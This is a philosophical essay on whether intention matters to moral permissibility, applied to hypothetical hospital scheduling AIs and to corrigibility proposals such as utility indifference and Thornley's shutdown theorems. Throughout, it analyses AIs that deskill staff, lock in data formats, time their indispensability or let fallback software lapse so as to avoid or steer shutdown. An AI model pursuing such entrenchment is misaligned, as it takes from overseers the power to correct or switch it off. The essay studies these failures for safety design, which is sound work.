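The philosophers Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon reject double effect. They think that an agent's intention affects how we should judge the agent, but does not by itself determine whether the act is permissible. In a passage that McMahan quotes, Thomson imagines a pilot who asks whether he may drop his bombs and is told that it depends on which deaths he would be intending. "What a queer performance this would be!" she writes, because she thinks the pilot should consider the facility and the children rather than his own intentions.

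Scanlon makes the same point in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*. A commander asks the prime minister to approve a raid that will destroy a munitions plant and, by killing civilians, probably weaken public support for the war. The prime minister would not reply that the answer depends on the commander's intentions. The raid is permissible if it would be justified as an attack on the plant alone. Otherwise, good intentions cannot make it permissible.

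Scanlon thinks double effect appeals to us because we use moral principles for two purposes, to decide what to do and to criticise how someone else decided. If a man breaks a promise to make money, the act is wrong because he had promised, while his greed is a flaw in how he decided. Lillehammer (2010) explains in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* that Scanlon later called these the deliberative and the critical question, and accused defenders of double effect of confusing them.

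A blog post, *Intention and (Im)permissibility* (2007), draws a test from Scanlon's work, which is to replace the bad intention behind a wrongful act with mere negligence and see whether the act is still wrong. For example, it is wrong to buy poison for a neighbour when you have good grounds for believing he wants to kill his wife, even if you never thought about it. Likewise, if the self-preserving scheduler had let the clerks' skills lapse out of carelessness, the hospital would still have dropped to −8, and any objection based on that damage would still apply. Moschella reports a related argument from the philosopher Steinhoff, who compares cases that differ only in the agent's intent and sees no difference in permissibility. The two schedulers also differ only in intent.

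McMahan, who defends the relevance of intention, acknowledged in 2009 that double effect had probably become a minority view among moral philosophers. But he does not think its defenders have to tell people to examine their own intentions. Conscientious people usually work out what is permissible before they form an intention. The terror bomber already has his reason, and he can sensibly ask whether he may drop the bombs *for that reason*. McMahan also thinks the critics' argument threatens the distinction between killing and letting die, which many of them want to keep. Frances Kamm argues that the terror bomber's victims can't object to his intention, because it gives them no objection based on how it affects them. Yet she and Thomson accept that killing is often worse than letting die, even though there too the difference can lie in what the agent does and not in what the victim suffers.

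In *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, FitzPatrick (2003) also defends the principle of double effect. He argues that critics misunderstand the role of intention in the principle, and he restates it using the distinction between a type and its particular instances, so that permissibility no longer depends on one agent's character.

Scanlon also argues that permissibility concerns options we can choose between, and that we can't choose what to see as a reason. He describes a woman who hates a man in mortal danger but rescues him because his death would enrich her political rival. It would be absurd to tell her not to save him unless she could do it for a better reason. Cavanaugh (2014), in *Double-effect Reasoning Defended*, replies that we shouldn't design our standards for acts around agents who can't respond to good reasons. McMahan answers more simply that her reason is unattractive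 but not wrongful, and that double effect rules out only wrongful reasons.

This exchange has different implications for AI. A scheduler may be no more able to choose its motives than the woman is, but its developers can influence them through training. The developers can therefore decide in advance what the system should aim at, and people can still criticize its aims afterwards.

Cavanaugh also doubts that Scanlon can condemn terror bombing without mentioning intention. Scanlon permits deadly force in war when it brings a military advantage, and denies that killing civilians to break public morale counts as one. Cavanaugh finds this ad hoc, since breaking morale may well help to win a war. Anyone writing a rule about dependence that ignored motives would similarly have to specify which benefits can justify a worsened fallback, and explain why prolonging a useful AI's service is not among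 them.

Both sides can agree that the self-preserving scheduler does an additional wrong. Scanlon accepts that intentions matter indirectly when people rely on them. Patients let hospital staff do things to their bodies that they would not let others do, on the understanding that the staff are trying to make them better. Similarly, the administrators handed over the rotas on the understanding that the AI would use them to staff the hospital. Unlike the time-saving scheduler, which is doing what they think it is, the self-preserving scheduler takes advantage of their mistake about what it is doing.

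### Permissible acts, bad motives and working oversight

The philosophers dispute whether an act is permissible. An overseer also needs to know what the act reveals about the AI and whether people can still correct the AI, and an act can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. Two more schedulers help show this. The careful scheduler shares a quarter of the awkward cases with the clerks, as described above. The thwarted scheduler wants to make itself indispensable and tries to deskill the clerks, but they practise in their own time and keep the old software running, so the hospital would still return to 0 without the scheduler.

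| Scheduler | Does double effect permit what it did? | What its choice reveals | Chance of a serious fault needed to justify shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-saving | Not if it could easily have limited the harm | Little concern for the fallback | 20% |
| Self-preserving | No, the harm was its means | A motive to stay on | 20% |
| Careful | Yes, if the gain is proportionate | Willingness to give something up to limit dependence | 12% |
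| Thwarted | No, it intended the harm as a means | A motive to stay on | 12% |

The careful scheduler and the thwarted one leave their overseers equally free to act, though the first behaved well and the second badly. So we can infer little about the current state of oversight from whether the AI behaved well, or about the AI from the fact that oversight is healthy.

An agent's wrongdoing also doesn't settle what those in charge of it should do. McMahan imagines a commander with a justified target and two available pilots. One has the right intentions but will probably miss or be shot down. The other is highly skilled but wants to kill the children in the hospital next door to the target. McMahan thinks the commander may send the skilled pilot, even though that pilot will be acting impermissibly, because the success of the mission matters more than the pilot's motives. The example depends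 on the commander knowing exactly what the pilot will do on this one mission, and administrators who leave an AI running for years can't be that sure of what it will do.

### What an AI's intention predicts

Intention has its clearest practical importance in predicting what an agent is likely to do next. Lillehammer notes that Scanlon himself grants intentions "predictive significance" for this reason. A comment under *Intention and (Im)permissibility* contrasts a missile with a fighter pilot. Once launched, the missile does the same thing whatever the general intended. The pilot may meet changed circumstances and have to choose between doing more military damage and killing more civilians, and his choice may depend on how he understood his mission at the start. A hospital AI is much more like the pilot, because it makes thousands of decisions a year.

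The earlier versions of the hospital AI illustrate the prediction. Version A's objective counts only this year's output, and version B's counts two years' output. Suppose the administrators now order both to train the staff, and both comply. Version A's output falls from 100 to 90, and version B's chance of staying on falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Each then discovers that it could store the rota data in a format nothing else can read. This would reduce this year's output by 5 units but make the AI harder to replace, raising its chance of staying on to 0.8.

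Version A, complying: 90

Version A, with the new format: 90 − 5 = 85

Version B, complying: 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150

Version B, with the new format: 95 + 0.8 × 100 = 175

Version B adopts the format, while version A leaves it alone. After the administrators closed one route to dependence, version B took another. It would take any route that raised its chance of staying on to 0.8, as long as that meant giving up fewer than 30 units. To stop it, the administrators would have to find every such route before it did. With version A, they only have to deal with the dependence that its ordinary ways of working produce as a side effect.

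The two versions would also respond differently to a request to undo the damage. Version B loses 40 units if the staff become independent, so it has an incentive to delay, argue or do the training badly. Version A has no stake in the staff's dependence. Training them reduces its output by 10 units, which gives it a small incentive against the remedy, but the administrators could remove that incentive by giving it credit for the time. The same offer would not work on version B, because it loses no output by training and its loss comes from the staff's independence. Overseers therefore have good reason to worry more about the self-preserving scheduler than about the time-saving one, even when both have done the same amount of damage.

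However, the argument is about future behaviour, so it doesn't reduce the harm that a shutdown would already cause. If the clerks have all left, the time-saving scheduler's willingness to retrain them is of limited use. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that people may lose the knowledge, resources and organisational capacity to change an arrangement, and argue that the important question is whether they can reverse it in practice. An AI that would gladly reduce dependence when asked may also go on increasing it for years if nobody notices and makes the request.

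A desire for output can make an AI persistent, just as a wish to stay on can. Version A gains 10 units whenever it avoids training the staff. If the administrators' order left any room for interpretation, Version A might give the clerks only trivial cases, or postpone their sessions whenever the wards were busy. It would do this with no thought of its own survival, and each time the administrators tightened the order, it would have the same reason to look for another way around it.

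## Cases that are hard to sort into means and side effects

Even a complete account of an agent's reasons can leave it unclear which results were means and which were side effects. One reason is what philosophers call the problem of closeness. Some harms are so close to what an agent intends that calling them unintended seems like a trick of wording.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with two operations. In one, a doctor removes a pregnant woman's cancerous womb, foreseeing that the fetus will die. In the other, a doctor performs an abortion to save the woman's life. People who apply double effect often call the death a side effect of the hysterectomy but a means in the abortion. Yet the doctor performing the abortion could reply that the woman would be just as safe if the fetus somehow survived, so its death is not part of the plan. One could also argue that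 both doctors intend the death. Philosophers have proposed several ways to draw the line, and none has clearly succeeded.

The hospital AI raises the same puzzle. Version A skips training to save time, so the staff's dependence was only a side effect. But suppose the staff were guaranteed to get no practice, whatever version A did. Training would then yield 100 instead of 90, because no time would go into practice sessions, and version A would do just as well by training the staff as by doing everything itself. So version A intends the staff to get no practice, though it does not intend them to lose their skills. That distinction may seem a weak excuse, since skills fade without practice.

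One response is to treat closeness as a matter of degree. The encyclopedia cites Peter Cataldo's report that the Catholic tradition uses five factors to judge whether a harm is proportionate, including how certain the harm is, how near it is to the act and how much it depends on the act. On this approach, version A needs a better justification for a loss of skill that will surely follow within a year than for one that might follow in ten years, and nobody has to decide whether it "really" intends the loss.

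Closeness also affects how reassuring it is for overseers to learn that an AI avoided shutdown only incidentally. An AI might hide a mistake so that its work looks good, and its overseers, unaware of the mistake, leave it running. Strictly speaking, staying on is a side effect of the concealment. A commenter on Thornley's proposal for keeping AI agents willing to shut down expected cases like this to arise naturally, and thought "incidental" described them poorly. The AI intends to keep its overseers ignorant, and their ignorance stops them from shutting it down.

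People's intuitions are an unreliable guide in such cases because disapproval affects them. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say an agent brought about a result intentionally when they think the result is bad. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who diverts a runaway trolley to save a rare wildflower and kills a track worker. Many people would say that this person intended the death, but would call it a side effect if the diversion had saved five people. In both cases, the worker's death does nothing to help save the flower or the people. Administrators who are angry about their hospital's dependence could likewise conclude that the AI planned it, and then justify their anger by citing the plan.

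### Being useful and being needed

If being useful to people and being needed by them were as close as the two halves of the surgical example, no AI could intend to be useful without also intending dependence. They are that close when dependence means lost benefit. The 10 points that the hospital gained from the scheduler in year 1 were the same 10 points it stood to lose, so an AI could not intend the gain and merely foresee the potential loss, just as a man cannot intend to walk uphill and merely foresee that his starting point will be below him.

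A worsened fallback is easier to separate from the AI's good work. When the careful scheduler shared a quarter of the awkward cases with the clerks, the hospital's performance fell by 1 point, but its fallback, meaning how well it could manage without the scheduler, stayed 7 points higher than it otherwise would have. If an AI could protect the fallback with so little loss of performance but lets it decay, the resulting dependence can't be excused as simply part of being useful.

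Some dependence falls between a means and a side effect. Suppose the hospital uses the time the scheduler saves to take on more patients. Treating them is a large part of the benefit, but if the administrators switched the AI off, those patients would join a queue that the old staff could never have cleared. The hospital would be worse off than before the AI came, because it had put the AI's work to good use. It could avoid this only by treating fewer people now, and might lose nearly as much benefit as it gained in protection. The amount of benefit it must give up to avoid the harm is therefore a rough measure of how closely the two are linked. Overseers can estimate that amount without knowing what the AI intended.

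### Using people's reliance without wanting them harmed

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Warren Quinn's revision of double effect distinguishes direct from indirect agency, so applying it does not require deciding whether the harm itself was a means. An agent harms people directly if it deliberately involves them in something, its purpose is served precisely by their involvement, and that involvement at least partly causes the harm. It harms them indirectly if it intends no such involvement, or if the involvement it intends does not contribute to the harm. For the agency to be direct, the harm does not have to be useful to the agent or unusually close to anything that is.

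A scheduler might encourage ward managers to bring it every staffing question, because the questions teach it how the wards work and help it draw up better rotas. The managers gradually stop working out the answers themselves and lose the skill. The scheduler gains nothing from this loss and would prefer that they kept the skill. Under the guarantee test, their reliance is intended and their loss of skill is a side effect. For Quinn this is still direct agency, because the managers lose their skill through the reliance that the scheduler set out to create, so the scheduler isn't excused by the fact that the harm was no use to it.

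Quinn allows direct agency that causes harm, but requires it to bring a larger benefit than indirect agency that does the same harm in similar circumstances. The time-saving scheduler seems to fall under the lower standard for indirect agency. It would work just as well in a hospital that had never employed clerks, so its benefit doesn't depend on involving them. They lose their skills because it leaves them out of the scheduling.

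Direct agency is a very wide category. A navigation app succeeds by getting drivers to follow its directions, and drivers who follow them for years may lose their sense of direction. The app achieves its purpose through the drivers' involvement, and the harm comes from that involvement, so it fits Quinn's description of direct agency. Most assistants and tutors would fit it too. If people think much of this is acceptable, something other than whether the agency is direct must explain why.

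Consent may explain why we judge some of these cases differently. The encyclopedia discusses a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades. Defenders of double effect usually say that he merely foresees his own death, even though he uses his own body as the shield. Shelly Kagan points out that if somebody else shoved the soldier onto the grenade, we would certainly say that this person intended the harm. The soldier's body is used in the same way in both cases, and one obvious difference is that he chooses to leap but not to be shoved. For AI, it would then matter whether the ward managers chose to rely on the scheduler, knowing what it would do to their skills, or whether the scheduler steered them into it.

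### The stipend

A commenter on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a forum post about the difficulty of building an AI that doesn't interfere with its own off switch, imagined an AI whose goal is to make money for its owner while it is on, and to do nothing in particular once the owner presses the shutdown button. The AI influences the government to pay a monthly stipend to everyone who runs a money-making AI, including its owner. The case involves no deception or deskilling. The commenter asked whether the AI is earning money legitimately or bribing its owner to keep it running, and doubted that the question had an answer.

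For the owner, at least, the stipend adds only to the benefit he would lose by switching the AI off. Switching it off would put him back where he started, so it is hard to say how the AI has wronged him. But other people also have an interest in whether he can and will switch it off. Taxpayers fund the stipend, and if this kind of AI turned out to be dangerous, every owner would have a financial reason to ignore the danger.

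The payment looks like a bribe because the owner would lose it if he switched the AI off. An AI that wanted only to enrich him should be at least as happy with a stipend he would keep either way, while one that wanted to stay on would prefer the conditional payment. If both schemes were available, the AI's preference would be evidence of its motive. But a government might be willing to subsidise AI use and unwilling to give out money unconditionally, in which case an AI with either motive would lobby for the conditional scheme.

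Another comment proposed settling the matter with interpretability (methods for working out what is happening inside a model). If these methods were good enough, they could be used to check whether the AI had considered that the stipend would make the button less likely to be pressed and, if so, whether it counted this as an advantage, a drawback or a neutral side effect.

The reply was that judging the purity of an agent's intentions is a deep problem. A revolutionary may want only to overthrow an unjust hierarchy, but end up in power. He never consciously sought power, but evolution may have given him behaviours that tend to win it, even if his mind contains no desire for it at any level. An AI's training could produce something similar. The AI might mention only money when it reasons about the stipend, but still have a habit of proposing schemes that entrench AI systems, which survived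 training because entrenched systems stay in use.

One participant thought this less serious given the level of interpretability that the proposal assumed. That is true if the tools can reveal what the AI tends to favour as well as what it thinks about. An overseer could then see that the AI reliably favoured entrenching schemes across many cases where others worked as well, and this is what matters, even if no thought about the shutdown button ever appeared. But an overseer who looked only for such a thought would clear both the AI and the revolutionary. As another comment observed, the search also assumes that the AI has a concept of its shutdown button. It would miss an AI that thought entirely in terms of renewed contracts or active accounts.

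The exchange then turned to an AI that has no preference about whether the button is pressed but still controls when people press it. The hospital example can illustrate this with invented numbers. Busy and quiet years are equally likely, the AI can produce 100 in a busy year and 40 in a quiet one, and the administrators would switch it off before half the busy years and half the quiet ones. Its expected output is 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 40 = 35 a year. If it makes itself indispensable before busy years, lowering the chance of shutdown to 10%, and easy to replace before quiet ones, raising the chance to 90%, its expected output rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 40 = 47.

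The overall chance of shutdown is still 50%. An overseer who checked whether the AI saw a lower chance of shutdown as an advantage would find that it did not. The commenter who had proposed the inspection added this kind of manipulation to the list of things to look for. Someone asked why it should matter if the total stays the same. The answer was that people want the button so they can choose when to press it, and they lose that choice if the AI makes them press it when they shouldn't and leave it alone when they should press it. So an AI can use dependence as a means of weakening oversight without any general wish to stay on.

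### Mixed motives

A system may also have both a motive to stay on and an ordinary one. Suppose version B produces only 90 a year if it trains the staff (T), but still produces 100 if it does all the work itself (D). As before, it cares about two years of output, and its chance of being kept on for the second is 0.9 if the staff depend on it and 0.5 if they don't.

D: 100 + 0.9 × 100 = 190

T: 90 + 0.5 × 90 = 135

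T with dependence guaranteed: 90 + 0.9 × 90 = 171

T with D's output guaranteed: 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150

T with both guaranteed: 100 + 0.9 × 100 = 190

Neither guarantee alone makes T as good as D. Ward and colleagues allow for this with the example of Alice, who donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. She wouldn't donate for any one of these benefits alone. They count all three as intended, because together they make up her reason. By the same rule, the hospital AI intends both the higher output and the staff's dependence.

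Yet the AI did not need the dependence motive to make the choice it made. If its chance of being kept on were 0.5 whatever it did, D would be worth 150 and T would still be worth 135. A developer who removed the AI's stake in dependence would have removed the intention and left the hospital exactly as dependent as before. Whether removing the motive changes anything turns on how much the AI can produce while training the staff:

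| Yearly output under T | D | T | Is dependence intended? | Choice if dependence did not affect the AI's chance of staying on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 190 | 135 | Yes | D, by 150 to 135 |
| 100 | 190 | 150 | Yes | Either, at 150 each |
| 110 | 190 | 165 | Yes | T, by 165 to 150 |

The AI chooses D and intends dependence in every row, but the intention clearly determines the choice only in the last. "It intended dependence" and "it would have behaved differently without that intention" are therefore separate accusations, and a rule about intent has to specify which one it means. If the rule forbids any dependence that the AI had a reason to want, it will condemn an AI for something that an innocent one would also have done. If it forbids only dependence that the AI would not otherwise have caused, it will allow an AI to intend dependence whenever an ordinary motive is strong enough to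 lead to the same choice.

Overseers also can't learn from a verdict of intent how much the motive weighed. In the original case, D is 55 better than T. Guaranteeing dependence closes 36 of that gap, guaranteeing output closes 15, and the last 4 close only when both are guaranteed. Suppose instead that dependence raised the AI's chance of staying on only from 0.5 to 0.51. D would be worth 151 and T 135. Guaranteeing output would bring T to 150, one short of D, so dependence would still count as intended, although it supplied only about a sixteenth of the AI's reason to choose D. Few people would want to treat these two systems alike. A standard based on intent would need a threshold for how much a motive must contribute, and Ward and colleagues' definition doesn't include one.

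### Ties and convenient omissions

When two options are equally good for the AI, it has no reason to choose one over the other. Suppose it must store the rota data in one of two formats that work equally well, but other software can read only one of them. If the AI doesn't care which it uses, the rejected format is already as good as the chosen one, even with no outcome guaranteed, so the AI intends nothing by its choice. It may still choose the format that other software can't read, which would lock the hospital in.

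In a comment under *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley distinguished the rule an agent uses to narrow its options from the tiebreaker it uses to choose among those that remain. The tiebreaker might be to choose at random or to keep whatever the agent already has, and either can produce lock-in. An AI that chooses at random between an open and a closed design ten times has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of never choosing the closed one, and one closed design may be enough to make the AI hard to replace. An AI that keeps what it has will never leave a closed design that somebody else chose.

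This is among the easiest kinds of dependence to prevent, because the AI loses nothing by its own standards when it breaks ties in favour of the reversible option. It is also the hardest kind of side effect to excuse under double effect. The Catholic version of the doctrine requires avoiding the bad effect when one can get the good effect without it, and here the AI had no good to weigh against the harm.

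When two options serve an AI's work equally well, even a very weak preference for staying on could decide between them. Thornley's proposal assumes that resisting shutdown uses resources an agent would do better to put into its work. A critic in the same discussion replied that resistance might use no resources the agent needs. The operators might leave an AI with idle time, or making up data for them might take less effort than collecting it. An AI that would never give up any output to stay on could still break every tie in favour of lock-in. If it chose the closed design in ten ties out of ten, its overseers could rule out chance, but an AI that always took the first option on an alphabetical list might leave the same record.

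The critic also described a button that will fail unless someone maintains it or protects it from sabotage by an outsider. The AI lets it fail because that is easier than protecting it. At the hospital, the old scheduling software might need a yearly update. The AI notices that the update is overdue and foresees that the software will stop working, but does nothing because that is convenient.

"Convenient" could mean that the update is a nuisance or that the lapse suits the AI. If the AI cares only about this year's output and the update would reduce that output by 2 units, the loss of the software is a side effect. If it also cares about next year and expects the lapse to help keep it running, both considerations favour doing nothing, and the case has the same structure as the one with mixed motives. A person can be glad of a side effect without acting to bring it about, as when someone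 moves house for a job and is pleased to get away from a noisy neighbour. An agent that adds up the value of everything it expects is much less able to do this, because whatever it welcomes goes into the total and usually becomes part of its reason.

The AI merely stood by, but that doesn't settle whether it intended the dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing the distinction between causing and allowing a harm with the distinction between intending and foreseeing it. An AI can let software lapse in order to become irreplaceable, and it can destroy software by accident. Soares and colleagues require a corrigible agent to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. If the software is part of what makes shutdown possible, that requirement would apply whatever the AI's reason for leaving it alone. The update might take an afternoon that the AI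 could plausibly claim to need for the rotas, but telling the administrators that it was overdue would take only a second.

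## Definitions of corrigibility that forbid trying to influence shutdown

In 2015, Soares and colleagues set out four requirements for corrigibility, including a duty to repair or report a broken safety measure. They used different kinds of verb in different requirements, which affects how each requirement applies to an AI that creates dependence without seeking it.

### The verbs in the 2015 requirements

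A corrigible system "must not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers". An attempt requires an aim, so this requirement depends on intent. An AI can violate it by trying and failing, but not by accident. The time-saving scheduler never tried to affect anyone's decision about shutdown, so it complies no matter how much the hospital's ability to manage without it declines.

The self-preserving scheduler is a harder case because it changed what the administrators stood to lose without changing their beliefs. Soares and colleagues don't define manipulation. Their example of a manipulative action, in their mathematical model, is one where the agent gives up some of its score to make shutdown less likely, but they warn that some actions of this kind are harmless. For instance, an agent might take extra trouble to make a new program corrigible, and its programmers might then trust it more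 and be less likely to shut it down.

A corrigible system also "must preserve the programmers' ability to correct or shut down the system". Preserving something means succeeding in keeping it, whatever the intent, so this requirement can be read as outcome-based. Whether the two schedulers meet it depends on what counts as an ability. In year 3, the administrators can still press the switch, and the scheduler will still stop. If that is enough, both schedulers preserve the ability, and would do so even with a fallback of −80. If the administrators must also be able to bear the consequences of stopping the AI, both schedulers may have failed.

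| Reading of the requirement | Time-saving scheduler | Self-preserving scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Do not try to make shutdown costly | Complies | Violates |
| Keep the switch working | Complies | Complies |
| Keep shutdown affordable | Violates, if −8 is too much to bear | Violates, if −8 is too much to bear |

Soares and colleagues probably meant something narrower. They explain the requirement by saying that a corrigible agent may create new agents only if those are corrigible too. This covers any software the scheduler writes, but not the clerks. Someone who thinks the time-saving scheduler violates the 2015 definition is therefore relying on a broad reading of one word.

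In their mathematical treatment of a shutdown button, Soares and colleagues wrote most of their conditions in terms of incentives. The agent's utility function, which scores every possible outcome, must give it no incentive to prevent or cause a button press. They wanted to remove the incentive rather than leave it in place and penalise bad behaviour, because an agent that still stands to gain from deceiving people will search for a form of deception that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare the penalty approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

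Version B of the hospital AI, which cares about two years of output, shows how a penalty can fail. It expects 190 units from doing all the work itself (D) and 150 from training the staff (T), so a 50-unit penalty for leaving them untrained would make it choose T. It would then adopt the data format that nothing else can read, as it did when the administrators ordered it to train the staff. Soares and colleagues would object even if no such format existed, because they consider it dangerous to run a system that is looking for one.

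### Compensating the AI for shutdown

Their main candidate for removing the incentive was utility indifference, a technique devised by their co-author Stuart Armstrong. The designers give the agent a compensating reward whenever someone presses the button, and they set the reward so that the agent expects the same total either way. It has two parts:

compensation = expected score if left on − expected score for shutting down

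The agent receives this compensation on top of whatever it scores for shutting down. Adding the first term removes any reason to prevent the button press, and subtracting the second removes any reason to cause it. Once someone presses the button, the agent still tries to shut down properly, because the compensation is the same whatever it does next.

In version B's case, the compensation replaces the 100 units it would have produced in the second year:

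D: 100 + 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 100 = 200

T: 100 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 200

The chance of being kept on no longer matters, so the AI has no reason to prefer D. Soares and colleagues proved more generally that, until such an agent learns whether someone has pressed the button, it chooses exactly as an ordinary agent would if it believed nobody was going to press it.

But if training the staff reduces output to 90 a year, the AI compares 200 with 180 and chooses D.

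| Yearly output under T | Without compensation | With compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | D, by 190 to 135 | D, by 200 to 180 |
| 100 | D, by 190 to 150 | Either, at 200 each |
| 110 | D, by 190 to 165 | T, by 220 to 200 |

Compensation prevents dependence when the wish to stay on decided the AI's choice, as in the bottom row. In the top row, the staff still become dependent, but for a different reason. T would still be worth 180 if they were certain to end up dependent anyway, so their dependence is now a side effect.

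The AI also has no reason to protect people's ability to do without it. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines halt safely when someone presses the shutdown button, but it won't if doing so is at all inconvenient, even if its shutdown instructions treat runaway machinery as a disaster. This is because a worse shutdown lowers the agent's score for shutting down but raises its compensation by the same amount. A hospital AI built this way would not give up any output to keep the old scheduling software working.

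Utility indifference can create a new motive for dependence. Since the agent plans as if nobody will press the button, it benefits from arranging for the button to be pressed whenever things go badly. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news". In their example, an agent will score 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It can raise its expected score from 5 to 10 by building an arm that presses the button on tails, because it then plans only for the future in which the coin lands heads.

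The earlier AI that makes itself indispensable before busy years (worth 100 units) and easy to replace before quiet ones (worth 40) behaves in the same way. Its scheme changes the chance of shutdown from 50% to 10% in busy years and 90% in quiet ones. With utility indifference, it looks at its expected output given that it stays on:

without influence: (0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 40) ÷ 0.5 = 70

with influence: (0.45 × 100 + 0.05 × 40) ÷ 0.5 = 94

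The ordinary AI gained 12 units from this scheme. The indifferent one gains 24, so it would sacrifice up to twice as much to carry the scheme out. Dependence in busy years is again a means to an end for this AI, even though its designers tried to make it indifferent to shutdown.

### When a preference becomes an attempt

Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely by trying to prevent it, or make a press more likely by trying to cause it. Its choice affects nothing else about the future.

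The theorem assumes six things about the agent:

1. Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. It thinks at least one step ahead.
3. It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has interfered with the button.
4. It is indifferent between gambles that differ only in how they divide the probability among outcomes it rates equally.
5. If it likes one option at least as much as another, and that one at least as much as a third, it likes the first at least as much as the third.
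6. It prefers a better chance of whatever it prefers.

Thornley proves that such an agent will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the button unpressed, and to get the button pressed if it prefers that.

Version B fits this model when D and T produce the same output. Choosing D over T then changes only the chance of shutdown, which falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The AI could have no other reason to prefer D, so anyone who sees it reliably choose D can infer that it is trying to stay on. This inference fails when training reduces output by 10 units a year, because D then brings extra output as well as a lower chance of shutdown, and the theorem doesn't cover that choice. A ban on *trying* to prevent shutdown then requires a separate test of what the AI was trying to do, such as Ward and colleagues' guarantee test.

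Thornley's other two theorems suggest that useful agents will often have a preference about the button. Imagine an agent that can discover zero to five facts in either a short or a long life, and that always prefers more facts when the length of life is the same. If it can compare every pair of outcomes, it can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 pairings of a short life with a long one. Patience makes a preference about the button harder to avoid. An agent that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today is, on natural assumptions, also willing to give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering tomorrow's 101.

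Developers could train the agent to dislike interfering with the button, so that it no longer meets the third assumption. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result. If developers penalised the agent for blocking access to the button, then for hiding its behaviour, and then for making threats, it might learn to avoid only those methods. The dislike might also be too weak to withstand an unusually good opportunity. Dependence would be especially hard to train against this way, because trainers would normally reward the actions that create it at the hospital, such as settling an awkward case quickly.

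### Agents that pay nothing to change when they stop

In a later paper, *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) drops the assumption that an agent can compare every pair of outcomes, and proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is a complete history of what the agent does and what happens, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent might prefer ten good rotas to nine over a single year, but it has no preference between any one-year history and any two-year history.

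Thornley argues that a competent agent of this kind will never give anything up to change the chances of being shut down at different times. Similarly, if an ice-cream shop were giving away a flavour chosen by spinning a wheel, and you had no preference among the flavours, you wouldn't pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel. Thornley calls this property in an AI neutrality. A neutral agent compares its options separately for each possible time of shutdown, and chooses an option that is better for at least one of those times and no worse for any other.

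His main example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip now and has a 10% chance of surviving to make two more later. If it resists, it makes none now but has a 90% chance of surviving to make two later. Resisting has the higher expected total, 1.8 against 1.2. A neutral agent allows shutdown anyway, because allowing it gives one paperclip instead of none if the agent is shut down early, and three instead of two if it is shut down late.

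Neutrality would have stopped version B from adopting the unreadable format after training the staff. Adopting the format lost it 5 units this year but made a second year more likely. A neutral AI would compare 95 units with the format to 100 without it if it runs for one year, and 195 to 200 if it runs for two, so it would leave the format alone.

The choice between D and T changes when training reduces the yield by 10 units a year. D then yields 100 units over one year and 200 over two, while T yields 90 and 180. Because D is better at either length, a neutral AI *must* choose it. The AI gives up nothing to stay on, and its greater chance of staying on is a side effect of doing better work.

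Thornley discusses such a case, in which a neutral agent builds a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because that is the most convenient place. He calls this accidental resistance, since the agent would have left the button alone if the button had been somewhere else. He proposes providing several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance.

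That should work for buttons, but dependence doesn't block any particular button. If the hospital installed ten switches, using any of them in year 3 would still take it from +12 to −8. The hospital needs several ways to draw up a rota. Those methods are also less likely to survive by luck than a scattered set of buttons, because when an AI does all the work itself, every other way of doing it falls out of use.

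An agent also loses nothing by influencing shutdown when its options are otherwise equally good, as with a choice between two data formats. Thornley expects such ties to be rare, and adds that people can make the agent lose more by resisting shutdown, for example by training it to dislike resistance. Even a weak and patchy dislike would help. In the hospital's case, a dislike worth one unit would settle the choice of format but would not outweigh the 10 units a year that the AI gains by leaving the staff untrained.

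Neutrality alone doesn't settle whether an agent should accept less this year for more next year, so Thornley derives a stronger rule that does. Under this rule, the agent maximises expected utility but ignores any effect its choice has on when shutdown happens. Suppose that connecting itself to every ward's records would lose the hospital AI 5 units this year and gain it 20 next year. It would have 95 units instead of 100 after one year, and 215 instead of 200 after two. If it gives equal weight to running for one year and running for two, it makes the connections, even if they also make it very hard to remove.

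Thornley accepts that agents following this rule may manage the news, but he expects this to cause little trouble. They can do so only by binding themselves in advance, for example by building a robot that will resist on their behalf if a coin lands heads. That takes resources, and an agent that can't bind itself won't resist once it sees how the coin has landed. But an AI can bind itself with few resources by making people depend on it. For example, a scheduler could teach the clerks the quiet summer rotas and keep the busy winter ones to itself. Shutting it down in winter would then be disruptive, even if it did nothing more.

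In one respect, Thornley's design leaves more room for preventing dependence than utility indifference does, because his agents can have preferences about what happens when they stop. Suppose designers make the hospital AI lose 40 units if the administrators switch it off after the first year and the staff can't cope. Training still reduces output to 90 a year.

| Design | Value of D | Value of T | Choice |
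|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximiser | 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 60 = 186 | 0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 90 = 135 | D |
| Utility indifference | 200 | 180 | D |
| Thornley's rule, equal weights | (200 + 60) ÷ 2 = 130 | (180 + 90) ÷ 2 = 135 | T |

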